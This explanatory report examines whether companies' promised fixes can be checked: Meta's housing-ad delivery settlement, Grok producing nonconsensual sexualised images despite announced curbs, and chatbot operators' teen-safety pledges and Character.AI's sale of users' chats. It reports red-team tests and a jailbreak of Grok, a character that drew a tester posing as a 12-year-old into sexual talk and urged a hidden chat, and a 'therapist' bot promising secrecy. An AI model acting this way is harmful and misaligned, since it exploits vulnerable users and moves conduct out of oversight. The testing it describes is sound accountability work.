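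An ad can reach fewer people overall and still reach more of the people the settlement was meant to help. Suppose an ad reached 700 white and 300 Black users before the fix, and 540 white and 360 Black users afterwards. The total fell by a tenth, but 60 more Black users saw the ad.

A company can also narrow the gap by showing the ad less to the favoured group and no more to anyone else, a problem researchers call levelling down. Imana and colleagues looked for this in the six tests with the hair product ad. In four of them, both of the groups they compared saw the ad less with VRS on. Six tests of a hair product ad aren't much evidence about housing ads, but they show that an ad can score better on the settlement's measure while fewer people in every group see it.

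The settlement's measure also counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues describe an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to the same woman. In an evenly balanced audience, the measured gap would be zero. But an ad for a flat is useful mainly to people who learn about the flat from it, and the woman learns nothing new from seeing it a hundredth time.

Every ad above the minimum size also counts equally towards the target, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could have met its main race target while ignoring the largest 19% of ads. To see how much that might matter, Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions.

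Nothing suggests that Meta neglected its biggest housing ads. In Guidehouse's results, ads with more than 1,000 impressions passed at a higher rate than all ads with at least 300. But an ad with 1,001 impressions is far smaller than one with a million, so these results don't show how the biggest ads did. Guidehouse could have settled the question by reporting results for several ranges of impressions.

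Imana and colleagues recommend using such size bands, counting people, and requiring that total impressions don't fall. They also tried a simpler fix, splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of their comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did for the same money. Landlords couldn't do this because they don't have a list of their audience by race, but Meta could, using the estimates it already makes. The researchers don't present the split as a finished solution, and equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences. Still, the result suggests that Meta could have narrowed the gap without making ads more expensive.

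Meta doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the study. It could fairly say that it built what the government asked for, and that the settlement never required it to reach more people or keep prices down. Slightly more expensive ads are also a reasonable trade for less discrimination. But neither Meta's reports nor the outside tests measured whether people in underserved groups contacted more landlords or found homes.

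### Job and credit ads, where no target applied

The settlement covered only housing, but Roy Austin Jr., Meta's vice president of civil rights, promised in 2022 that the company would voluntarily use the new system for job and credit ads too. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been a question of will rather than feasibility.

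Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again on three audiences, this time declaring it as a job ad and as a credit ad:

| How they declared the ad | Share of the audience that was Black |
|---|---|
| Not declared, VRS off | 60–65% |
| Job or credit ad | 55–60% |
| Housing ad | 43–44% |

The job and credit versions missed the 10% limit for housing every time when measured against the estimated baseline of 42%. Meta had extended the system as promised, at least in name, but the system barely changed who saw this ad. The test covered only one ad, and outsiders can't see what settings Meta used. Still, the same ad was close to balanced in housing, the only category where a court could enforce a numerical target, which is fairly strong evidence that the target itself made a difference.

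### What checking remains

The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, and the court had authority over it only until then. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced an extension, so court oversight has almost certainly ended. The settlement no longer requires Meta to run VRS, meet the targets or pay a reviewer, though Meta may still be doing some of this voluntarily.

Public checking seems to have stopped before the settlement expired. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page about the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025. Guidehouse was due to report every four months, which meant about five more reports before the settlement expired, but none appears to be public. Guidehouse may well have written them, since the settlement required it to send its findings to Meta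 and the department but didn't require anyone to publish them.

The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta. The government's promise not to sue over these allegations expired with the settlement, so the government appears free to sue over how Meta delivers housing ads today. It would first need evidence that the skew had returned, and the settlement no longer entitles it to regular reports that might provide that evidence.

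Outsiders can still buy test ads. The 36 pairs in the 2025 study had a combined budget of $1,440, and the method needs nothing from Meta beyond the figures it gives every advertiser. Nobody appears to have repeated the study and published the results since the settlement expired. A repeat would show whether housing ads still get the stronger treatment now that Meta has no target to meet, or whether their audiences have become as skewed as those for the job and credit versions.

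## Grok and sexualised images of real people: promises tested from outside

Researchers testing Meta's fix had to buy advertisements and then work out who had seen them. An image generator is easier to check because anyone with an account can request an image and look at the result. Reuters reporters tested Grok this way in January 2026, as soon as its operators announced new restrictions, and again two weeks later.

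Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that can create and edit images. On Musk's social network, X, a Grok account answers users' requests in public posts. People can also use Grok privately, including through a separate app and website. X's main promise covered the public posts much more clearly than private use.

### How the images spread

In late December 2025, X introduced an "edit image" button that let users alter other people's photographs. According to DW, complaints soon followed that users were removing clothes from photographs of women and children. DW also cited a Reuters count of 102 public requests in ten minutes to edit photographs of people.

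The best-known estimate of the total is in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It estimates from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Because the 23,000 figure comes from a sample, it could be too high or too low, though Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) treats it as a minimum. Even half that figure would mean Grok produced over a thousand sexualised images a day that appeared to show children.

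Most of the people in the pictures were women, and someone could be depicted without ever having used Grok. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March.

The editing button made abuse easy, but xAI had already chosen to allow more sexual content than its rivals did, and had introduced a "spicy mode" for adult material the previous summer. Virginia, which later sued, alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and put few limits on sexual content, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

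### What X and xAI said they would change

| Date in 2026 | Statement or change | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | X warns that people who make illegal content with Grok will face consequences | Grok itself |
| Early January | xAI calls the problem an "isolated" lapse and says it is urgently fixing its safeguards | Which safeguards, in which product, by when |
| 9 January | Only paying users can generate or edit images | Anyone willing to subscribe |
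| 14 January | X says it has stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing in public posts | The private chatbot, app and website, except in places "where such content is illegal" |
| 9 March | xAI denies that Grok can still produce sexual images of people without their consent | Nothing |

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the warning to users, which may have deterred some people but wasn't a promise to fix anything. The description of the lapse as "isolated" comes from Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). News reports also quoted Grok's own replies on the subject, which are worth even less as promises because a chatbot can't commit its operator to anything.

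Limiting the tool to subscribers meant fewer people could misuse it and probably made those who did easier to trace. But Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that "a month's subscription is not a robust solution". Virginia was harsher, saying the change "simply made that generation profitable".

The 14 January announcement was the first promise specific enough to be shown broken, but its limits were easy to miss. X applied the further restrictions only in jurisdictions where the images were illegal, and it didn't name those jurisdictions. It was unclear whether Britain fully qualified. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence there, but creating one didn't become an offence until 6 February, according to Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator. Until then, X could have kept the wording of its promise while Grok still made such images for British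 users in private.

Reporters tested the restrictions almost immediately. Their results, described in *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*, suggested that some restrictions had reached X but that the separate Grok app and website could still be used to undress people in images.

### What the reporters found

Nine Reuters reporters in the US and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and told the chatbot that the people shown hadn't consented. Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) announced the findings, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the counts:

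| Round | Attempts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

The first round began on the day X announced its restrictions, so some of the 45 images may have come from a system the company was still updating. The second round is more damaging because Grok still complied two times out of three a week after 20 January. xAI's lawyers later told a Dutch court that the company had put stringent safeguards in place by that date.

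The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of progress. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten, and the second batch of requests may not have been equally difficult. xAI's safeguards also can't be credited with all the failed attempts. Of the 24 failed attempts, only seven produced a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave an error, didn't reply, or drew somebody else.

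Reuters put the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. The reporters hadn't tried to disguise what they wanted. The refusals show that chatbots from xAI's competitors could recognise these requests in January 2026.

The part of the fix that X had promised most clearly seems to have worked. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images. This mattered to the people in the photographs because a public reply puts the image in front of their friends and colleagues.

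xAI answered Reuters' questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies". Neither company said whether it had changed anything between the two rounds.

### Later evidence, and how much it proves

Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported a think tank's finding that most of the user-generated Grok content it had analysed from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. Because xAI allowed some adult content, that share doesn't show how many of the images depicted real people who hadn't agreed to them.

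In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it. WIRED's review showed that xAI was failing to find and remove such images. It is weaker evidence that Grok was still making them, because an image on the site in June could be several months old.

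Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that the security firm Mindgard could still get prohibited images from Grok, though Grok refused Axios' own attempts. It also reported that Mindgard had previously got more realistic graphic images from ChatGPT.

Nobody appears to have repeated Reuters' test since January and published the number of attempts. By December 2026, the last known success rate for undisguised requests, 67%, was more than ten months old. The true rate could have been unchanged or close to zero.

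### What a repeated test can prove

One success disproves a claim that a system can no longer do something. It doesn't show how often the harm occurs, which depends on both the success rate and the number of requests. Suppose users made 100,000 abusive requests a day before a restriction and 80% succeeded, and afterwards they made 10,000 a day and 67% succeeded. A tester would see a modest improvement in the success rate, but the number of images would have fallen from 80,000 a day to 6,700.

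The Center for Countering Digital Hate could estimate a total in January because so many of the images were in public posts. Images made in the private chatbot aren't public unless someone shares them. When X cleaned up the public account, it therefore reduced the harm but also removed outsiders' best way of measuring it. xAI could make up for that loss by publishing how many requests of this kind it receives and how many get past its safeguards.

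Even if Grok had refused all 43 requests in the second round, the result would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 7% under the 3/n rule. Determined users can also try repeatedly. If a filter misses 5% of requests at random, 64% of people who try 20 times will get at least one picture. xAI would have to report how many users succeed as well as how many requests get through.

Possessing an intimate image of a child is a crime in Britain even if a computer made it, so newsrooms and other outsiders can't test Grok's safeguards for children the way Reuters tested those for adults. Only the company and the authorities can establish whether the safeguards for children work.

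For images of adults, the next step would be to run the same set of requests every month on photographs of volunteers, much as researchers have repeated audits of face-analysis software. The testers would have to keep some of the requests secret, or xAI could pass by blocking only the ones it knew about. They should also record why each attempt failed, because a request that returns an error message may produce an image later.

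### What Ofcom asked X to prove

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, according to the Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026), but Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It called the restrictions of 14 January "a welcome development" but said it still wanted to know what had gone wrong and what X was doing to fix it (Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix*).

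The regulator then sent X legally binding requests for information, with fines for late, incomplete or inaccurate answers. It can therefore demand the facts that the companies wouldn't give Reuters, such as what X changed and when.

But British law had a gap much like the one in X's promise. The Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other. It doesn't generally cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person, unless the image is pornographic, when the rules require age checks. In February Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It could pursue X over the public account, where the restrictions had worked best, but not xAI over the app and website, where reporters were still getting the images.

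In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X changed its systems immediately when told. That fault wasn't directly related to the Grok reports. Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding about the deepfakes. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

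X has agreed with Ofcom to review reports of suspected hate and terrorist content within set times and to send the regulator quarterly figures. It met these targets in its first report, though Ofcom still had concerns about how well it was removing the material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X doesn't appear to have agreed to any such target for Grok's images. It could, for example, promise to remove reported deepfakes within a few hours, and Ofcom could check that without new powers over chatbots.

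### The Dutch court's order and the European Commission's inquiry

A court in Amsterdam made the strictest demand for proof. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, asked xAI and X in February to withdraw Grok's undressing function and then sued. On 9 March the companies wrote to Offlimits, categorically denying that Grok could still produce such content. That same day, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person from a single photograph (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*).

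That one video was enough for the court because the companies had claimed so much. The Record reported in *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines* that the judge acknowledged X had done some work on the problem. But Golunova (2026) wrote in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the companies had not shown that their measures worked. In effect, the operator had to prove that its fix worked, while Offlimits only had to raise a reasonable doubt.

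xAI had also argued that nobody could guarantee to block 100% of abusive requests. It was right about that, and a company that admits its filter is imperfect can still defend it with a low failure rate. xAI gave the court a flat denial instead, and the court pointed out that the two arguments contradicted each other. It also rejected xAI's claim that responsibility lay with the users who typed the requests.

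On 26 March the court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It barred X from offering Grok while the violations continued. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that in practice the order applies worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives.

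The court also gave xAI ten working days to confirm in writing how it had complied, though Offlimits would still have to run its own tests of Grok. Neither side appears to have published that confirmation or announced that any penalty is due. WIRED's findings in June don't establish whether xAI complied, since pictures of an American congresswoman don't prove that Grok would still digitally undress someone living in the Netherlands.

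The European Commission has moved more slowly. On 8 January it ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. That law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. According to Vergnolle, X had filed three reports without mentioning Grok as a risk, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

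The Commission still hadn't reached a decision when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs a new rule when it hasn't enforced its existing ones. The criticism is fair, but a ban on the tool should be easier to apply to the Grok app than a law about the risks of a social network.

### California and the other American states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026 and sent it a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Bonta doesn't appear to have announced a penalty, a settlement or any test of whether the company complied.

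Two other states, Virginia and Oregon, sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. New Mexico followed on 1 December, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children living in the state (MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026)). Minnesota has banned AI-generated fake nudes. xAI is challenging that law as unconstitutional, but in September it failed to get the law suspended while the case proceeds, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

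xAI, which has renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave a much fuller reply to these suits than it had given Reuters. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It also said that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways round them, Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported. The company has sued at least three groups of users or individuals itself. None of this included a failure rate.

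Virginia's case is unusual because it treats the promise to fix Grok as part of the offence. The state alleges that X's January statements were "false, deceptive or misleading" because people could still make the images through the app and website. It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. X could answer that its statements were about public posts, where the restrictions seem to have largely worked. Virginia would then have to persuade the court that an ordinary reader would have read the announcement as a promise about Grok as a whole.

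## Chatbot companies' promises to protect teenagers

Reporters could check X's promise about Grok by uploading photographs of themselves. Outsiders have much less evidence for checking a company's promise to make chatbot conversations safer for teenagers, because those conversations happen in private and sometimes continue for months.

OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI promised to protect teenagers in or just before autumn 2025. Character.AI's users talk and role-play with chatbot "characters", many of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in 2024. Her lawsuit alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. More families later sued the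 company.

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT. That month Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said those passages were mistakes and removed them.

### What the companies promised

| Operator | Date in 2025 | Promise | Deadline | Delivery |
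|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 29 August | Train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them, and limit which characters they can use | None | Meta said the training was under way |
| OpenAI | 2 September | Let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, and warn them if ChatGPT detects acute distress | Within a month | Launched on 29 September |
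| OpenAI | 16 September | Predict users' ages and apply the under-18 rules when in doubt | None | Rollout began in January 2026 |
| Meta | 17 October | Let parents switch off one-to-one chats with its AI characters | Early 2026 | In January 2026 Meta announced a wider pause |
| Character.AI | 29 October | End open-ended chat for under-18s and introduce age checks | 25 November | In force from 25 November |

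OpenAI met the deadline for its parental controls, and Character.AI met the deadline for its ban. Anyone with a test account could confirm that the features existed.

The Raines' lawsuit sought age verification, parental consent for minors, an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI's September announcements included weaker versions of the first two requests but not the audits, which would have let someone outside the company check whether the other changes were working.

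In December 2025, Connecticut's attorney general joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general demanding stronger safeguards from 13 companies, including all three of these operators. In their letter, they asked for independent audits, with the auditors free to publish their findings without a company's approval.

### How many parents a warning can reach

OpenAI's warning to parents works only if the parent and teenager have both agreed to link their accounts and the teenager uses the linked one. A teenager can open another account in a few minutes. ChatGPT must also detect the teenager's distress, and the warning must reach the parent in time.

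Suppose 1,000 teenage users are in acute distress, 200 of them have accounts linked to a parent's, and OpenAI's system recognises 70% of those 200 cases. The parents of 140 teenagers would receive a warning. OpenAI could truthfully report a 70% detection rate while warning the parents of only 14% of the teenagers in acute distress. Outsiders would need both the detection rate and the share of teenage users with a linked parent to judge the feature.

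Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* cites a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. The two missed warnings show that parents can't rely on getting one. But with only four accounts, the true share of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

More warnings wouldn't always be better. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise a false alarm and argued that this was better than staying silent. That seems right for a teenager about to attempt suicide, but a false alarm could lead a worried 15-year-old to stop talking, or to open an account that no parent knows about. OpenAI would have to count false alarms as well as misses to know whether its balance between them was good.

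### OpenAI's marks for its own replies

OpenAI has published more numbers than many operators have. In October 2025 it reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Unacceptable replies therefore fell by about three fifths, from 23% to 9%.

OpenAI defined an acceptable reply, chose the conversations, and scored the replies with its own software, though it did consult more than 170 mental health clinicians. Choosing hard cases was sensible because they reveal failures that ordinary conversations would not, but it also means the 9% figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT replies badly in normal use.

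The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran its own comparison and got a worse result. It sent 120 prompts about topics such as self-harm and eating disorders to both GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o, and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. If the two models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six, so the test is only weak evidence that GPT-5 was less safe. It is stronger evidence that GPT-5 wasn't much safer than GPT-4o on these prompts.

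OpenAI objected that the group had tested the models before the company's October changes and through its interface for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. Both objections are fair. The group could answer them by sending the same prompts through ordinary ChatGPT accounts registered to 15-year-olds. OpenAI could also let clinicians it hadn't hired grade a random sample of its test conversations.

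Even a small error rate affects many people at this scale. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users a week, that was about 1.2 million people of all ages. If ChatGPT replied badly to 1% of them, 12,000 people would be affected each week.

### Meta's pause on AI characters

Even before Reuters published Meta's rules, a group of senators had demanded answers from the company, and a digital rights organisation had complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, according to 404 Media.

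Meta's August promise to retrain its chatbots set no target, so a single bad reply couldn't show that the company had broken it. The October promise was more specific, but it relied largely on parents to find and use the setting that switched off Meta's AI characters. Teenagers whose parents did so could still use Meta's general assistant.

In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version. The suspension would also cover people who gave an adult's birthday but whom Meta's software flagged as possibly younger. This interim remedy went further than the fix Meta had promised, and Meta deserves some credit for it, since teenagers who can't open the characters can't have romantic conversations with them.

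But the pause only reduces exposure, so it isn't evidence that Meta has made the characters safer. The new version will need its own test before teenagers can use it, and Meta's general assistant needs testing now.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI's promise was the strictest of the three. The company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it would limit these conversations to two hours a day and gradually reduce the limit. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company called these steps "extraordinary" and more conservative than those of its peers, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

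The company needed to make a drastic change. It had said its service was safe for children aged 13 and over, but Futurism, a technology news site, found that minors could use characters devoted to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Harrison Dupré (2026), who writes for the site, also described characters that imitated school shooters. If the company removes open-ended chat for teenagers, it doesn't have to find every harmful character, because users it correctly identifies as teenagers can't talk freely with any of them.

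A guide for parents from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the ban as in force from 25 November. This is evidence that Character.AI introduced the ban as promised, but the guide doesn't measure how many teenagers still get through. The day after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported praise from child safety advocates and doubts about how the company would verify ages.

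Those doubts were well placed, because the ban depends entirely on the age check. The numbers in this example are invented, except that one user in ten is under 18, roughly the share of Character.AI's US accounts registered to minors. Each version of the check covers a million users:

| | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minors identified | 90% | 70% |
| Share of adults wrongly restricted | 5% | 1% |
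| Minors who can still chat | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Adults wrongly restricted | 45,000 | 9,000 |

Under the strict check, a third of the people restricted are adults, who will complain, while the 10,000 teenagers it misses have no reason to. A company that adjusts its age check in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more lenient. Its customers will then seem happier, but the check will miss more teenagers.

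Outsiders can easily test what happens when a user admits to being 15. The check meant to catch teenagers who lie about their age would be much harder for them to test, because adult researchers don't write or behave like 15-year-olds. The company could run that test with families who volunteer, and publish the share of teenagers the check misidentifies as adults. It doesn't appear to have done so, and it is now selling the service.

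In autumn 2026, Character.AI still had 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors. This doesn't prove the ban failed, because teenagers could keep an account for videos and stories, and many accounts may have been dormant. A count of teenagers' open-ended messages before and after 25 November would be much more useful.

### Why this harm is hard to count

Chatbot companies are almost the only ones who can count their chatbots' failures to protect teenagers. A bus camera in Austin can record a robotaxi passing a school bus, but when a chatbot encourages a teenager to stop eating, the only witness may be the teenager, who may not think anything has gone wrong. Parents often find the conversation only after a tragedy. In an August 2025 letter, the attorneys general told AI companies that their "immediate access to data about user interactions" makes them the first line of defence, PPC Land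 reported.

Lawsuits are a poor substitute for that count. At least seven families have sued Character.AI, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. Families may need months to find the conversations and hire a lawyer, so a year without a new suit could mean the harm had stopped or nobody had discovered it yet. Suicide also has many causes, so even a complete list of deaths among users wouldn't show how many the chatbots had contributed to. Testers look at the chatbots' replies for this reason.

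A count of bad replies depends on how a bad reply is defined. Brinsa describes a test in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old and Kai, a Character.AI character who was supposedly 21, took part in a sexual exchange. The company's filter blocked one message, but Kai then tried to move the conversation to a private chat, writing that "no one can see us". A company that measured blocked messages could record this conversation as a success, even though a tester who judged the whole conversation would call it a serious failure.

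OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation goes on. A test that grades a single reply will miss this. Smalley reported that the U.S. Department of Justice put average use of Character.AI at two hours a day, so testers would need to keep talking for hours to reproduce typical use.

A good result can also go out of date, because a new model may be worse at detecting despair even if it is better at mathematics. OpenAI would have to repeat its suicide and self-harm tests on every new model and publish the results even when they got worse. After each release, outsiders could run the same long, scripted conversations from accounts registered to teenagers, and clinicians could grade the replies without knowing which version produced them.

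### Who has to report what

The FTC can compel companies to answer some of these questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measured, tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children. The orders did not give parents a right to see the answers.

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Both require safety protocols, and California's law adds protections for minors and auditing requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. From July 2027, California's law also requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

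The number of referrals will show whether companies make any, but not how many they should have made. If a chatbot's referrals halve, fewer suicidal users may have talked to it, or it may have failed to refer more of them. The state could learn more by requiring companies to have independent clinicians review a random sample of conversations and estimate the share of suicidal users who got no referral.

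Private settlements provide even less evidence. Character.AI settled the families' cases for an undisclosed amount, Harrison Dupré reported, and nobody appears to have published a term requiring the company to prove its safeguards work. In Meta's housing case, by contrast, the government made the targets and the reviewer part of a public settlement.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company assured users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could delete their accounts. It planned to sell the business, or close the platform if nobody made a suitable offer.

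The sale included the chats from more than 21 million US accounts. Some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale also included the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. If those scores came from the company's efforts to protect vulnerable people, those efforts also produced a list of those people that it could sell.

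Forty-two attorneys general objected to the plan to auction off Character AI users' private chats. They cited the privacy policy's statement that "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They also complained that the proposed deal did not limit what the buyer could do with the data. The buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete it, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

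Character.AI had an answer to the first complaint, because its policy also allowed it to transfer personal information if someone bought the company, and a buyer can't run the service without users' accounts. But Smalley reported that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer. The office wanted to know what the company had told users about a sale in earlier versions. A teenager who signed up in 2023 may have agreed to quite different terms.

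The company's own characters had made matters worse. Jones recounts that in a test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist told the tester that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". A chatbot can't commit its operator to keeping conversations private, but a lonely 14-year-old could hardly be expected to know that.

On 18 November the Justice Department's office appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on whether and how to allow the sale of personal data. On 1 December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction. The company had been formed less than three weeks earlier with money from the New York investment firm Octave. Its bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*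 (2026).

The next day, Character.AI made a much more specific promise in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), announcing that no accounts of under-18 users, "or their associated data", would go to the buyer. The attorneys general had asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations, so this appears to meet a large part of their objection.

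It may still leave out a lot of children's conversations:

- **Users who have since turned 18.** Someone who confided in a character at 16, two years before the sale, is now an adult. The promise covers the accounts of under-18 users, whereas the attorneys general objected to the sale of any chats that users had created as minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, quotes their filing on this point.
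- **Minors registered as adults.** The company can exclude only the teenagers it has identified. Every teenager whom the age check missed is in the data as an adult.
- **What the models learned.** Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations, and the models are part of the sale. Jones points out that deleting a chat doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

The third gap is the hardest to close. The attorneys general asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data, and cited cases in which the FTC made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for example, the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models built with data collected from young children through its Kurbo programme. Destroying such models here could eliminate much of what the buyer is paying for and leave less money for creditors. However, Character.AI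 has told the buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from, so the ombudsman could at least identify which models were trained on minors' chats.

Chats from users who have since turned 18 would be much easier to find. For each chat going to the buyer, the ombudsman could check whether the user's registered age was under 18 at the time. But this wouldn't reveal minors who had registered as adults.

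### Whether the buyer inherits the promises

People will keep using Character.AI's chatbots after the sale, so it matters whether the new owner keeps the ban on open-ended chat for teenagers. Cruise's cars, by contrast, left the streets when General Motors closed the company, so its promises about them could no longer be broken.

Bankruptcy law makes it easy for a buyer to avoid the seller's old obligations. Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows, so that buyers will pay more. Smirks and Pangs signed a contract to buy them on 16 November, when its bid was $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract also required a court order that cleared the buyer of liability for users' interactions with the chatbots before the sale and imposed no obligations that the buyer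 hadn't accepted.

In the contract, Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about age checks, minors and users' consent, so that the buyer would know what it was getting. These assurances gave teenagers and parents no rights, and they expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that date. The two sides may have changed these terms when the price rose, and the exclusion of minors' accounts suggests that they changed at least some.

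Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the earlier privacy policy but could change its practices if users consented. The attorneys general, however, found nothing in the contract that would hold the buyer to the policy. Both may be right, since the law can impose a duty that a contract leaves out, but with a judge's order, users wouldn't need a later lawsuit to find out.

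The ban on open-ended chat is less protected than the privacy policy. Character.AI adopted the ban voluntarily, going beyond California's 2025 law. That law applies to whoever runs the chatbots, so the new owner will still need a protocol for users who mention suicide, but it won't necessarily have to keep 15-year-olds out of open-ended chats.

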